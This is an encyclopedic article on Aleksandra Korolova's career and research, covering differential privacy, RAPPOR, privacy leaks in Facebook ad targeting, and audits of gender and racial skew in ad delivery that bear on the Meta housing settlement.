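# Aleksandra Korolova: career and research

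## Education, appointments and awards

Aleksandra Korolova is a Latvian-American computer scientist at Princeton University who studies data privacy and how algorithms affect the people they sort, rank and advertise to. She helped design RAPPOR, a Google system for gathering statistics from users' software. It was the first commercial deployment of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that including or excluding any one person's data changes published results very little. She was one of the researchers who showed that Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements unevenly by gender and race, without the advertisers' knowledge. More recently she has worked on testing AI systems, and since February 2026 she has served on a United Nations scientific panel on AI.

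### Riga, MIT and Stanford

Korolova grew up in Latvia and graduated from Riga secondary school no. 40. In the biography on her website, she recalls weekends spent training for mathematics olympiads and learning algorithms at Progmeistars, a programming school. She then earned a bachelor's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her first attempts at research were in mathematics, in Dan Spielman's class on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message, and in Joe Gallian's research programme for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota.

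Korolova received her PhD in computer science from Stanford in 2012. In her thesis, she studied how companies can mine and share user data while keeping a measurable promise of privacy. The thesis includes two attacks on a social network's advertising system and a method for publishing search data. Stanford gave it the 2011–12 Arthur L. Samuel Thesis Award for the best computer science PhD thesis.

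Sources differ on who supervised Korolova's doctorate. Her biography names two advisers, Rajeev Motwani and Ashish Goel. Stanford's catalogue entry for her thesis, *Protecting privacy when mining and sharing user data* (2012), lists Goel as primary adviser and also names Nina Mishra and Tim Roughgarden, but omits Motwani. He died in 2009, about three years before the thesis was finished, so he could not have been an adviser of record on it. Both sources are right, because the catalogue lists advisers of the submitted thesis, while the biography covers the whole doctorate. Neither records when Goel took over or whether he and Motwani advised her jointly for a time.

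### Google, USC and Snap

After Stanford, Korolova worked at Google as a research scientist. A speaker's biography for an April 2022 event, *Aleksandra Korolova* (2022), places that job before her move to the University of Southern California (USC). Neither it nor her own biography gives the years she joined and left Google. She had probably left by the time Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova published *RAPPOR* in 2014, since its title page lists her at USC and the other two at Google.

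That doesn't quite match Princeton University's notice of her next appointment, *Board approves 17 faculty appointments* (2022), which lists her as an assistant professor at USC from 2015 to 2022. She may have accepted the job in 2014 and started the following year, as academics often do, or held another position at USC first. The safer start date for the professorship is 2015, because it comes from a formal notice of appointment.

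Her full title at USC was WiSE Gabilan Assistant Professor of Computer Science, a named junior post; WiSE stands for Women in Science and Engineering. She still held it in April 2022. Princeton University's *Understanding and Mitigating the Privacy and Societal Risks of Advanced Advertising Targeting* lists a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant in her name that started at Princeton on 1 July 2022, which suggests that she moved there in early summer. USC's *Viterbi Faculty Directory* still listed her as an adjunct research assistant professor in August 2026.

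Korolova also served as a privacy adviser to Snap, the company behind Snapchat. This is the least documented of her posts. Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence* places it before 2022 but gives no dates, and neither does Korolova. The role could easily have overlapped with her USC professorship, but this is a guess.

### The joint post at Princeton

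Korolova holds a single professorship at Princeton in "computer science and public affairs", shared between the Department of Computer Science and the School of Public and International Affairs. She says on her home page that prospective doctoral students may apply through either one, so they can train in computer science or public policy.

She is also associated faculty at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where researchers study digital technology and public policy together. Her CITP profile, *Aleksandra (Sasha) Korolova*, lists her as a member of the centre's steering committee and director of the information technology track of the Technology and Society certificate, which students take alongside their main degree. Postdoctoral researchers who want to join her group apply through CITP's fellowship programme.

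As of November 2026, Korolova is an assistant professor at Princeton, the same rank she held at USC and the first step on the American tenure track. She is also the Jonathan Dickinson Bicentennial Preceptor, one of the preceptorships Princeton gives to assistant professors as a distinction. Her profile on the Princeton computer science department's website, *Aleksandra Korolova*, listed her as on leave in September 2026, though she was still taking on new students that month.

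### Awards for the privacy research

Two of Korolova's awards honour particular papers on privacy, and they came at opposite ends of her career so far.

Korolova's earlier award was the 2011 Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies, or PET Award. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner and Microsoft presented it, according to *PET Award winners named* (2011), a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The award was created in 2003 to encourage technology that protects privacy. PETS, the research symposium that keeps the list of winners, names two papers for 2011. One, by a team of five, showed how published genetic studies can leak the identity and diseases of the people in them. The other was "Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads: A Case Study", which Korolova wrote alone while a doctoral student. It showed that an advertiser on Facebook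 could learn private facts about individuals through microtargeting, which means aiming ads at a very narrow group. In announcing the prize, the Commissioner noted that Facebook changed its advertising system a week after hearing from her, and that the new version remained open to the same class of attack. Korolova later served on the committee that picks the winners in 2018, 2024 and 2025.

RAPPOR was a runner-up for the same award in 2015. In 2024 it won a larger prize, the Test-of-Time Award of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), where Korolova and her co-authors had presented it. The award goes to papers from ten years earlier, so the judges can consider what became of an idea as well as its initial promise. That makes it better evidence of influence than most prizes. Some accounts wrongly date RAPPOR's award to 2025. ACM SIGSAC, which gives the award, lists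 RAPPOR as the only winner for 2024 and three other papers for 2025 in *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award*.

### The NSF CAREER project

In 2020, Korolova received a CAREER award, an NSF grant that funds research by early-career faculty. She was one of six assistant professors of engineering at USC to receive one that year, then a record for the school. Her project is titled "Towards Privacy and Fairness in Multi-Sided Platforms". *Six USC Viterbi Faculty Win NSF CAREER Awards* (Shah, Dawson and Harrison, 2020) describes multi-sided platforms as services that let two or more groups deal directly with each other, such as Facebook, Google, YouTube and LinkedIn. Neither USC's announcement nor Korolova's summary of the project gives the size of the grant.

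The project aims to find and reduce the harms, especially unfairness and discrimination, that can result when platforms optimize their algorithms for revenue and user engagement. It also aims to make differential privacy usable for sharing data in settings specific to platforms.

Some of the resulting work is theoretical. *Robust Allocations with Diversity Constraints* (2021), which Korolova wrote with her former adviser Goel and three colleagues, is one of the papers that NSF lists under the grant. It studies how to divide users among competing advertisers when one of them adds a constraint, such as reaching men and women equally. Under arule that meets the paper's two conditions, the other advertisers do not lose out when one adds such a constraint, and the advertiser that adds it does not gain much by doing so. Nash welfare meets both conditions, and almost every other natural rule fails.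 It chooses the division that maximises the product *v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ*, where *vᵢ* is the value advertiser *i* gets from its share. The gap between Nash welfare and the other rules persisted in a simulation of ad allocation on real-world data.

Another paper under the grant deals with markets such as those for school places and job interviews, where an algorithm has to estimate how good each candidate is and may be wrong. It treats that uncertainty as the main potential cause of unfairness and accounts for it in its definition of a fair allocation. The project's other work on fairness relies heavily on audits.

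### What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of what an algorithm does to people, often run by outsiders who cannot see its code. It is more like the tests investigators have long used to catch landlords who discriminate than like a financial audit, where accountants can examine the books. In the landlord tests, two people who differ only in race ask about the same flat, and the investigators compare the answers without needing to know what the landlord was thinking.

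Many of Korolova's audits are black-box audits, which use only the inputs and outputs available to an ordinary user or advertiser. To audit an advertising platform, the auditor buys ads like any other customer and reads the reports on who saw them. Other researchers can repeat the test because it requires no special access.

It is hard to work out whom to blame for who sees an advertisement, because the advertiser chooses who may be shown it (ad targeting) and the platform chooses who within that audience actually is (ad delivery). An auditor studying the platform has to isolate delivery. If an ad for a driving job goes mostly to men, that is a skew, a difference between demographic groups in how often an ad is delivered to them. A skew alone proves little, because more men than women may have been online that day, rival advertisers may have bid up the price of reaching women, or more men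 in the audience may have been qualified.

Korolova, in *Towards Privacy and Fairness in Multi-Sided Platforms*, a summary of the CAREER project, sets out a way round this:

1. Find two jobs that call for similar qualifications, but where men mostly hold one and women mostly hold the other.
2. Advertise both at the same time, to the same target audience.
3. Compare the share of men and women who saw each advertisement.

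If men make up 60% of the viewers of both ads, that may only reflect who was online. But if they make up 60% for one ad and 40% for the other, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the gap, factors such as who was online can't explain it either, because they affect both ads equally. The gap then comes from the platform's own decision about which ad suited whom, which has followed the existing stereotype. With this design, Korolova and her colleagues found gender discrimination on Facebook and no evidence of it on LinkedIn.

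"No evidence" is the right phrase, because a black-box audit is better at proving a skew than at ruling one out. Auditors often lack data on the race or gender of the people who saw an ad and have to infer it from other information. A paper in NSF's records of a later grant shows that uncorrected errors in this inference hide real skew, and it offers a correction that makes the test more sensitive. Even so, outside auditors see only totals, and only for the ads they have paid to run.

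Part of the CAREER project looked at audits done with a platform's support. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union had proposed giving vetted researchers privileged access to social media platforms, and the EU wrote such access into law for the largest platforms with its Digital Services Act of 2022. Because this access could expose users' data and trade secrets, the project proposes giving the auditor only limited access to the platform's relevance estimators, the scores that predict how well a piece of content suits a given user. Random noise is added to what the auditor sees to protect privacy, and the auditor makes up for the noise with a bigger sample. For one measure of fairness, the researchers put the required sample at about four times the size in typical conditions, and never more than 6.34 times. A large platform can handle that increase, but the scheme needs the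 platform to cooperate or a law to compel it.

### Awards for the audits, and the Sloan and PECASE honours

Korolova's research on discrimination in ad delivery won an honourable mention and a recognition for its contribution to diversity and inclusion in 2019 at CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, which she wrote with Basileal Imana and John Heidemann, was a runner-up for best student paper at the 2021 Web Conference. In 2025 her ad-delivery work won a best paper award at FAccT, the main computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

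Korolova received two further honours as an individual rather than for a particular paper. She was awarded a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2024, which provides $75,000 over two years that fellows can spend flexibly. Other scientists nominate the candidates, and Princeton University's *Three faculty members named Sloan Research Fellows* (2024) lists the criteria as research accomplishments, creativity and the potential to become a leader in the field. Schwarz (2024), in *Aleksandra Korolova awarded 2024 Sloan Fellowship*, reported that five Princeton faculty members received the fellowship that year.

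Korolova received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE) in January 2025. It is the US government's highest honour for early-career researchers, though about 400 people received it in the same round. Federal agencies nominate candidates, and the White House science office coordinates the selection. The NSF nominated Korolova, according to Princeton University's *Korolova and Russakovsky receive Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers* (2025). The citation in the NSF's record of the award, *Aleksandra Korolova*, praises "groundbreaking research" without mentioning a specific project. The record lists both Princeton and USC as her institutions, which fits a nomination from the agency that had funded her CAREER project at USC.

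## Privacy research at Stanford and Google

In her thesis, *Protecting privacy when mining and sharing user data*, Korolova asked how search engines and social networks can use records of user activity to improve their services, and share those records with outside researchers, without exposing the users. Removing users' names isn't enough to protect them. In 2006, AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 people, replacing each username with a random number. Within days, a New York Times reporter had traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, whose searches ranged from local landscapers to her friends' diseases. AOL's chief technology officer resigned over the release.

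*Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009), by Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, explained that scrambling the words of each search also fails. Common words stay common after scrambling, so anyone who has another search log can match the two by frequency. A company can't know in advance what other information an attacker has, so Korolova and her co-authors wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever the attacker knew.

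### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had supplied one in 2006 with differential privacy. In the form Korolova used, a randomised algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*A*(*D₁*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D₂*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every pair of datasets *D₁* and *D₂* that differ in one person's data, and for every set *S* of results that the algorithm might publish. "Pr" stands for probability. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any result. If ε is ln 2 and δ is zero, for example, no result can become more than twice as likely because a particular person took part. A smaller ε means more privacy, and usually more noise.

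δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break the ε limit. Korolova and her co-authors advised keeping δ below one divided by the number of users, because a larger value could allow somebody's data to be completely exposed. They left the choice of ε to the company because there is no firm rule for it.

### Publishing search data

Korolova did the 2009 work as an intern at Microsoft Research, with Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Alexandros Ntoulas. They gave up on publishing a full search log and aimed for a table of queries, with the number of times people typed each one and clicked on each result. Their algorithm has four steps:

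1. Keep only the first *d* queries from each user, and a fixed number of clicks, so that nobody can influence the table very much.
2. Count how often each query occurs, add random noise to the count, and select the query only if the noisy count is above a threshold *K*.
3. Publish each selected query with its count, using fresh noise.
4. Publish a noisy count of the clicks on each of the query's top ten results. The links themselves are no secret, because anyone can type the query and see them.

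The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, and *b* controls its spread. For the selection step, the best settings are *K* = *d*(1 − ln(2δ/*d*)/ε) and *b* = *d*/ε. If *d* is 20, e^ε is 10 and δ is 0.00001, then *K* is 140 and *b* is about 8.7. A query that people typed more than 170 times is then almost certain to appear in the table, and one they typed fewer than 110 times is almost certain not to. Publishing the counts in steps 3 and 4 adds to the total ε.

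A plain cut-off at 140 would look almost the same, but it would not be differentially private. One person's search could push a query over the cut-off, and an attacker who knew all the other searches could then tell that this person had typed it. The noise hides this, but it can't reduce δ to zero because the algorithm publishes only queries that somebody typed. If only one person types a query, there is a tiny chance that the noise will lift it over the threshold, but it could not be published if that person had not typed it.

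The researchers tested the algorithm on the logs of a major search engine. They could publish at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries from one week in October 2007, but these covered up to 34% of all searches because popular queries account for so much of the traffic. That share was highest with a cap of around 20 queries per user. A higher cap includes more data but also requires a higher threshold.

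They also tested whether the published table was useful, this time with a year of searches. In one test, they counted searches containing "fear of" to find out what people fear. The top nine fears were the same in the private table as in the original log, in a slightly different order. Four of them were social, such as fear of intimacy, compared with one in the top nine of a telephone survey. In another test, a program suggested search terms that an advertiser might want to buy. With the private table, it produced only 13–25% as many suggestions for shoes and colleges as it did with the full data, and 4–7% as many for suicide and depression. Most of these suggestions were sound, since more than 78% also came up with the full data. The proof requires a cap on each user's clicks, but the researchers did not apply one in this test, so the click counts had weaker protection than the theorem guarantees.

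Korolova and colleagues identified a weakness in their own scheme that they did not know how to fix. An attacker could open enough accounts to push a private string, such as somebody else's credit card number, over the threshold. With the settings above, this would take about 184 accounts. Korolova writes in *Publications* that Google's open-source differential privacy library adopted the work's ideas in 2019.

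### The cost of a stronger guarantee

Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2018) showed in *Publishing Search Logs* why pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, is unworkable for search data. They had independently developed essentially the same algorithm, which they called ZEALOUS.

Under pure differential privacy, anything that could appear in the table when many people search for it must also have some chance of appearing when nobody does. That chance is tiny for each item, but with a vocabulary of 900,000 words and up to three words per query, there are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible pairs of consecutive queries. For a typical case with a million users and ε = 1, Götz and colleagues proved that any purely private algorithm with even a 1% chance of keeping each very frequent pair would make more errors overall than one that published nothing.

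They then compared two ways of relaxing pure differential privacy. Korolova's version, which they call indistinguishability, adds δ to the probabilities. Their own version, probabilistic differential privacy, requires the pure guarantee to hold except with probability δ. They proved that the probabilistic version is stronger and that their algorithm can meet it with suitable thresholds.

Their proof that the two differ uses an odd algorithm, which publishes a search history chosen at random from every possible history except the first user's real one. This algorithm satisfies indistinguishability with a tiny δ, yet every output breaks the pure guarantee because it rules out one history for the first user. The gap in the definition is real, but the leak is very small. It is a good reason to prefer the stronger proof where one is available, but weak evidence that the 2009 algorithm endangered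 anyone.

The second team's experiments also showed the trade-off in setting the cap. In a month of searches by 500,000 people, raising the cap from 1 to 40 items per user cut the number of distinct queries the team could publish from 3,334 to 408.

### Private facts from Facebook's advertisements

*Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2011) showed that Facebook's advertising system could leak users' private information, even though Facebook did not publish their data or sell it to advertisers. An advertiser could define an audience so narrowly that only one person fitted it. Facebook matched people to ads using details they had hidden from the public, then told the advertiser whether anyone had seen the ad. The advertiser could therefore learn a hidden detail even if the person never clicked. Korolova correctly inferred a friend's age this way for a few cents, although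 the friend had hidden it from everyone else. If a person did click, the advertiser could learn more, such as an interest in a sensitive subject that the person had never mentioned on Facebook.

After she reported this in July 2010, Facebook added a check that steered advertisers towards a broader audience if the estimated reach was below about 20 people. Korolova argued that a determined attacker could still get round the check, though she didn't test this. She preferred matching ads using only what users had made public. That would have made the targeting Facebook sold less precise and given the company a reason to nudge users into sharing more. Her doubts about the check proved justified when Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) found that advertisers could still reach a single person on Facebook without that person knowing.

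Her thesis also deals with social networks. One result is a lower limit on how much privacy must be lost for a network to make good recommendations based on people's connections.

### RAPPOR and randomised response

The 2009 algorithm requires users to trust the search company with their raw data and protects that data only from everyone else. RAPPOR, which Korolova designed with Úlfar Erlingsson and Vasyl Pihur, does not require that trust. Each user's computer adds the noise before sending anything, so Google never receives the true answer. Researchers call this the local model of differential privacy, and the arrangement with a trusted data holder the central or curator model.

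RAPPOR builds on randomised response, a technique from the 1960s for asking people embarrassing questions. In a simple version, each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25% of the time. Any single "yes" is therefore deniable, and ε is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

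The total can still be used to estimate the true share of yeses. Suppose 4,000 out of 10,000 people say yes. If nobody's true answer were yes, about 25% would have said yes by chance, and each percentage point of true yeses adds half a point to the total. The estimated true share is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%. If the 10,000 are a random sample, the margin of error is about two percentage points, roughly double what it would be without the coins.

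This breaks down if someone asks the same question every day. Erlingsson and colleagues gave the example of a person who answers 100 times, with fresh coins each time, and says yes 75 times. The odds that the true answer is no are then about one in 7 × 10²³. A browser that reports daily needs something better, and it also has to report text, such as the address of a homepage, instead of a yes or a no. RAPPOR handles both problems in stages:

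1. **Bloom filter.** The browser turns the text into a row of bits, all zero at first. A few hash functions, which are fixed recipes for turning text into numbers, pick out the positions to switch to one. In Chrome the row had 128 bits and there were two hash functions. Different texts can switch on the same bits.
2. **Permanent noise.** The browser replaces each bit with the result of a fair coin flip with probability *f*, and otherwise leaves it alone. It stores this noisy row and uses it for every later report on the same text, so an attacker who averages many reports recovers only the noisy row.
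3. **Per-report noise.** Sending the stored row itself would give each browser a recognisable fingerprint. For every report, the browser therefore makes a new row, in which a stored one becomes a one with probability *q* and a stored zero becomes a one with probability *p*. Chrome used 0.75 and 0.5.

Google then counts how often each bit is on across all the reports, subtracts the count expected from noise, and looks for the texts that best explain the remainder. To do this, Google needs a list of candidate texts. RAPPOR also divides the browsers into groups with different hash functions to avoid confusing texts that share bits.

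### What RAPPOR found in Chrome

Google wanted to know which unwanted programs were changing people's browser settings. About 14 million Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics sent RAPPOR reports each day. Erlingsson and colleagues used the homepage data in these reports to identify 31 unexpected domains, some probably set as homepages by malicious software. They tested 8,616 candidate addresses. Fewer than 0.5% gave a statistically clear signal, but those accounted for about 85% of the total.

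The researchers estimated that, at best, they could detect a homepage domain shared by more than 0.1% of users, or about 14,000 people. This seems inconsistent with their own theory, which requires about 100 million reports to find something that rare, even with less noise than Chrome added. Either way, they could not detect rare homepages. This protects people with unusual settings, but it also hides any malicious program that is still new or uncommon.

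In a smaller trial, the researchers looked for a malicious program called BADAPPLE.COM among the processes running on 10,133 Windows computers. RAPPOR detected it, along with nine ordinary Windows processes, and it accounted for an estimated 2.6% of the 186,792 reports.

### The privacy settings

For the Chrome homepages, Erlingsson and colleagues gave an ε of 0.5343, which applies to an attacker who sees one report. Their formula for an attacker who sees every report a browser ever sends is 2*h* ln((1 − *f*/2)/(*f*/2)), where *h* is the number of hash functions. Chrome's settings of *h* = 2 and *f* = 0.75 give about 2.04. A single report can shift the odds between two possible homepages by a factor of at most 1.7, and a full history can shift them by up to 7.7, compared with 3 for the coin version above. Google could collect the full history, so 2.04 is the fairer number to quote.

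Even that figure applies only to one statistic, from one browser, about something that doesn't change. The risk grows if the same person reports from several devices, or if Google collects many related facts at once. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledged these limits and noted that users still have to trust the operator to design the collection properly. They recommended using RAPPOR only alongside other safeguards, such as deleting data after a time.

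Part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on a good value for ε. When RAPPOR came out, values in the research literature ran from 0.01 to 10, and at 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that values vary even more in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about the settings they use. Access Now, a digital rights group that examined Google's and Apple's systems, also called for openness so that people can make informed choices. The RAPPOR paper is open in this respect, because it includes everything a reader needs to calculate the less flattering number for Chrome's homepages.

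### Google's part, and the end of RAPPOR in Chrome

Erlingsson and colleagues first posted the paper on 25 July 2014. It lists Korolova at USC, but Google did the engineering. Google had already put RAPPOR into limited use in Chrome by then, and the three authors thank "our many colleagues at Google" in the acknowledgements. Korolova probably did her share of the work while she was still at Google. In October 2014, Google announced the Chrome tests to the public in *Learning statistics with privacy, aided by the flip of a coin* and released RAPPOR as open-source software.

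Chrome no longer uses RAPPOR. Mironov, in *Differential Privacy in the Industry*, dates its use there to 2014–2019. *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018) records that in July 2018 a Chrome developer removed it from the statistics on two web features because another measurement system, UKM, had taken over. That explains only those two cases. Google may have had other reasons for dropping the rest, but RAPPOR's need for millions of reports to detect anything uncommon was always a serious drawback.

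### The hybrid model and other work at USC and Snap

That drawback is large in the coin example. With 10,000 people and ε = ln 3, the coins alone typically throw the estimated number of true yeses off by about 87. A trusted curator who collected the real answers and added Laplace noise to the total could typically be off by one or two with the same ε.

At USC, Korolova worked on a compromise called the hybrid model. Some users trust a central curator with their raw data, and the curator adds noise before publishing anything. Everyone else adds noise on their own device, as in RAPPOR. Both groups get differential privacy at the level of trust they accept, and an algorithm combines what they send. Even a small group of trusting users can help a great deal, for instance by supplying the list of popular searches that a local system needs to decode its reports. One weakness is that people who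 trust a company may not search for the same things as people who don't.

*BLENDER* (2017), the first of her papers on the hybrid model, applies it to web search. Her main collaborator on the subject has been Brendan Avent, who wrote *BLENDER* with her and three others. In 2020, Avent, Yatharth Dubey and Korolova published a study of how to estimate averages in the hybrid model. The same year, she published a more theoretical paper with Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and two others about combining a small curator with users who add their own noise.

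Two papers from 2018 probably came out of Korolova's advisory work for Snap, though she doesn't label them that way. One, written with Pihur and five others, is about training machine-learning models with differential privacy. The other takes a practical approach to recommending friends while protecting privacy, a problem for which her thesis had found a harsh trade-off.

She also kept looking for privacy leaks in everyday technology, including Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and phone apps that can track people through nearby Bluetooth devices. With Basileal Imana and John Heidemann, she studied what the internet's address-lookup system reveals about its users. The three later audited advertising platforms and studied ways for a platform to give auditors access to its algorithms without exposing its users.

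## Audits of discrimination in online advertising

Korolova's early attacks on Facebook exploited ad targeting, but her audits mostly deal with ad delivery, which the platform controls. US law forbids discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, but for years the public debate was almost entirely about targeting. In 2016, ProPublica revealed that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude African Americans. By March 2019, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, but these restrictions did not apply to ad delivery.

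### How a neutral audience produces a skewed result

Whenever Facebook has space for an ad on someone's screen, it holds an instant auction among the advertisers who have targeted that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Facebook ranks the ads by a total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

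Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for an ad aimed equally at men and women, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 2 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 1 cent in an auction for a woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents in both, the employer reaches only men, without asking for that or knowing about it. In practice the value of rival ads varies, so the usual result is an audience skewed toward men rather than the total exclusion of women.

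Prices can also skew who sees an ad. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an employer with a small budget loses more of the auctions to show ads to women, so its ad reaches mostly men.

### Testing a pair of ads

Korolova and her colleagues isolate the platform's predictions by comparing pairs of ads. Suppose two job ads with the same timing, budget and audience reach 5,000 people each, and women make up 55% of the viewers of one and 45% of the viewers of the other. The standard test of whether chance could explain the gap is

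z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and p is the share of women among all the viewers together, here 50%. The bottom line comes to 0.01, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one percentage point. The actual gap is ten points, which makes z = 10. Auditors often set the bar at 1.96, which chance clears about one time in twenty. Here a gap of two points would have been enough.

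The test accounts only for chance, so pairing the ads has to rule out other explanations. The formula also treats the two sets of viewers as independent, although some people may see both ads, and only the platform knows how many do.

### The 2019 study of Facebook

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to show that Facebook's delivery could by itself skew an ad's audience. Researchers had suspected this but not established it. The team spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Korolova worked with Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, and Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a non-profit.

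Korolova and her coauthors first varied the daily budget for the same ad. Its audience was more than 55% male on the smallest budgets and less than 45% male on the largest. They then held the budget fixed and changed the ad's content. With the same targeting, an ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the image. When the two ads had a blank image and no text, their audiences were 48% and 40% male.

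To test whether Facebook was only responding to who clicked, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while a computer could still read the image. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was still about 60% men for the masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones. Viewers couldn't see the difference between the pictures, so their reactions couldn't explain the gap. This is the study's best experiment because it suggests that Facebook classified the images automatically, though it can't show how the classifier works.

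Facebook reports viewers' gender and location but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They uploaded names from North Carolina's public voter records, taking white voters from one group of media markets and Black voters from another. They could not classify the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside these markets.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job to one such audience, with five different pictures for each. The people shown the lumber ads were over 90% male and over 70% white, while those shown the janitor ads were over 65% female and over 75% Black. For housing ads, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy. To check that geography wasn't the cause, they reran each housing ad with the locations of the Black and white voters swapped.

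Ali and colleagues called these differences "skew" rather than discrimination, and they made no claims about how Facebook delivers other people's ads. Facebook could have replied that more men than women are qualified for lumber work.

### Jobs with equal qualifications

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) interpret Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, as allowing advertisers to favour people who meet the genuine requirements of a job. A platform could therefore argue that skewed ad delivery only reflected qualifications. To remove this defence, they paired similar jobs whose workforces differ in gender makeup and ran ads for each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three different audiences.

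| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% male) | Instacart (over 50% female) | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% female) | Netflix (35% female in technical jobs) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% female across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% female across jewellery shops) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

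On Facebook, ad delivery was skewed by gender in the same direction as the existing workforce. The Domino's ad went to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, for example, though someone who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries. The figure for the gender makeup of Domino's drivers comes from a pay report on some of its British stores, while the ads were for jobs in North Carolina, but the conclusion holds as long as Domino's American drivers are also mostly male.

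Imana and colleagues had asked Facebook to show these ads to people likely to apply, so Facebook could still have blamed the advertiser's choice of goal. They repeated the test with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed significant skew, which makes it much harder to hold the advertiser responsible.

The LinkedIn result is reassuring but weaker. The one significant run was barely significant, with a z of 2.15, and the paper is inconsistent about which way the skew went. In nine independent tests, chance would produce at least one such result more than a third of the time. But the sales ads on LinkedIn got only 349 to 521 views each. With 450 views per ad, a gap has to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest skew. LinkedIn also withheld the location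 of 31–44% of viewers, which the researchers needed to infer gender.

The audit ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, but it doesn't prove that Facebook broke the law. It is unsettled whether Title VII applies to ad platforms, and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them, may also give the platforms some protection.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted about half or more of their applicants. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad went to a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the gap was significant in five.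 The gap grew when they used pictures from the colleges' own ads. The pairing can't fully control for any differences in how well people know the colleges. The finding still matters because some for-profit colleges leave students with heavy debts and poor job prospects.

### Did the studies lead to the Meta settlement?

In June 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change its ad delivery. The dates are not enough to show that Korolova's findings led to the settlement.

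The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed its complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and issued a formal charge on 28 March 2019. Ali and colleagues first posted their study, which mentions HUD's action, on 3 April. HUD had already alleged discrimination by Facebook's own algorithms as well as by its advertisers, so it didn't get that idea from the published study. The audit of job ads came two years later and didn't deal with housing.

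The study could still have strengthened the case. Facebook had responded to the charge by saying that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system caused discrimination, and within a week the study provided public evidence of skewed delivery of housing ads. The Justice Department's lawsuit, filed on 21 June 2022, alleged much the same gap that the researchers had measured between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it.

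The Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms* traces the suit to HUD's investigation and charge, and doesn't mention outside research. Neither does the department's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The US attorney in Manhattan credited "this ground-breaking lawsuit" for the change, according to Claims Journal (2022). Government lawyers may have relied on research that they didn't name in public summaries. Imana and colleagues wrote in 2024 that earlier audits "supported legal action", but the evidence doesn't show much more than that. Facebook's civil rights audit cited the 2019 study, according to Korolova, which is clearer evidence of influence on the company itself.

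### What Meta agreed to do

Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and launched it for US housing ads in January 2023. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta presented VRS as a way to distribute ads more equitably and promised to extend it to job and credit ads, although the settlement didn't require that extension.

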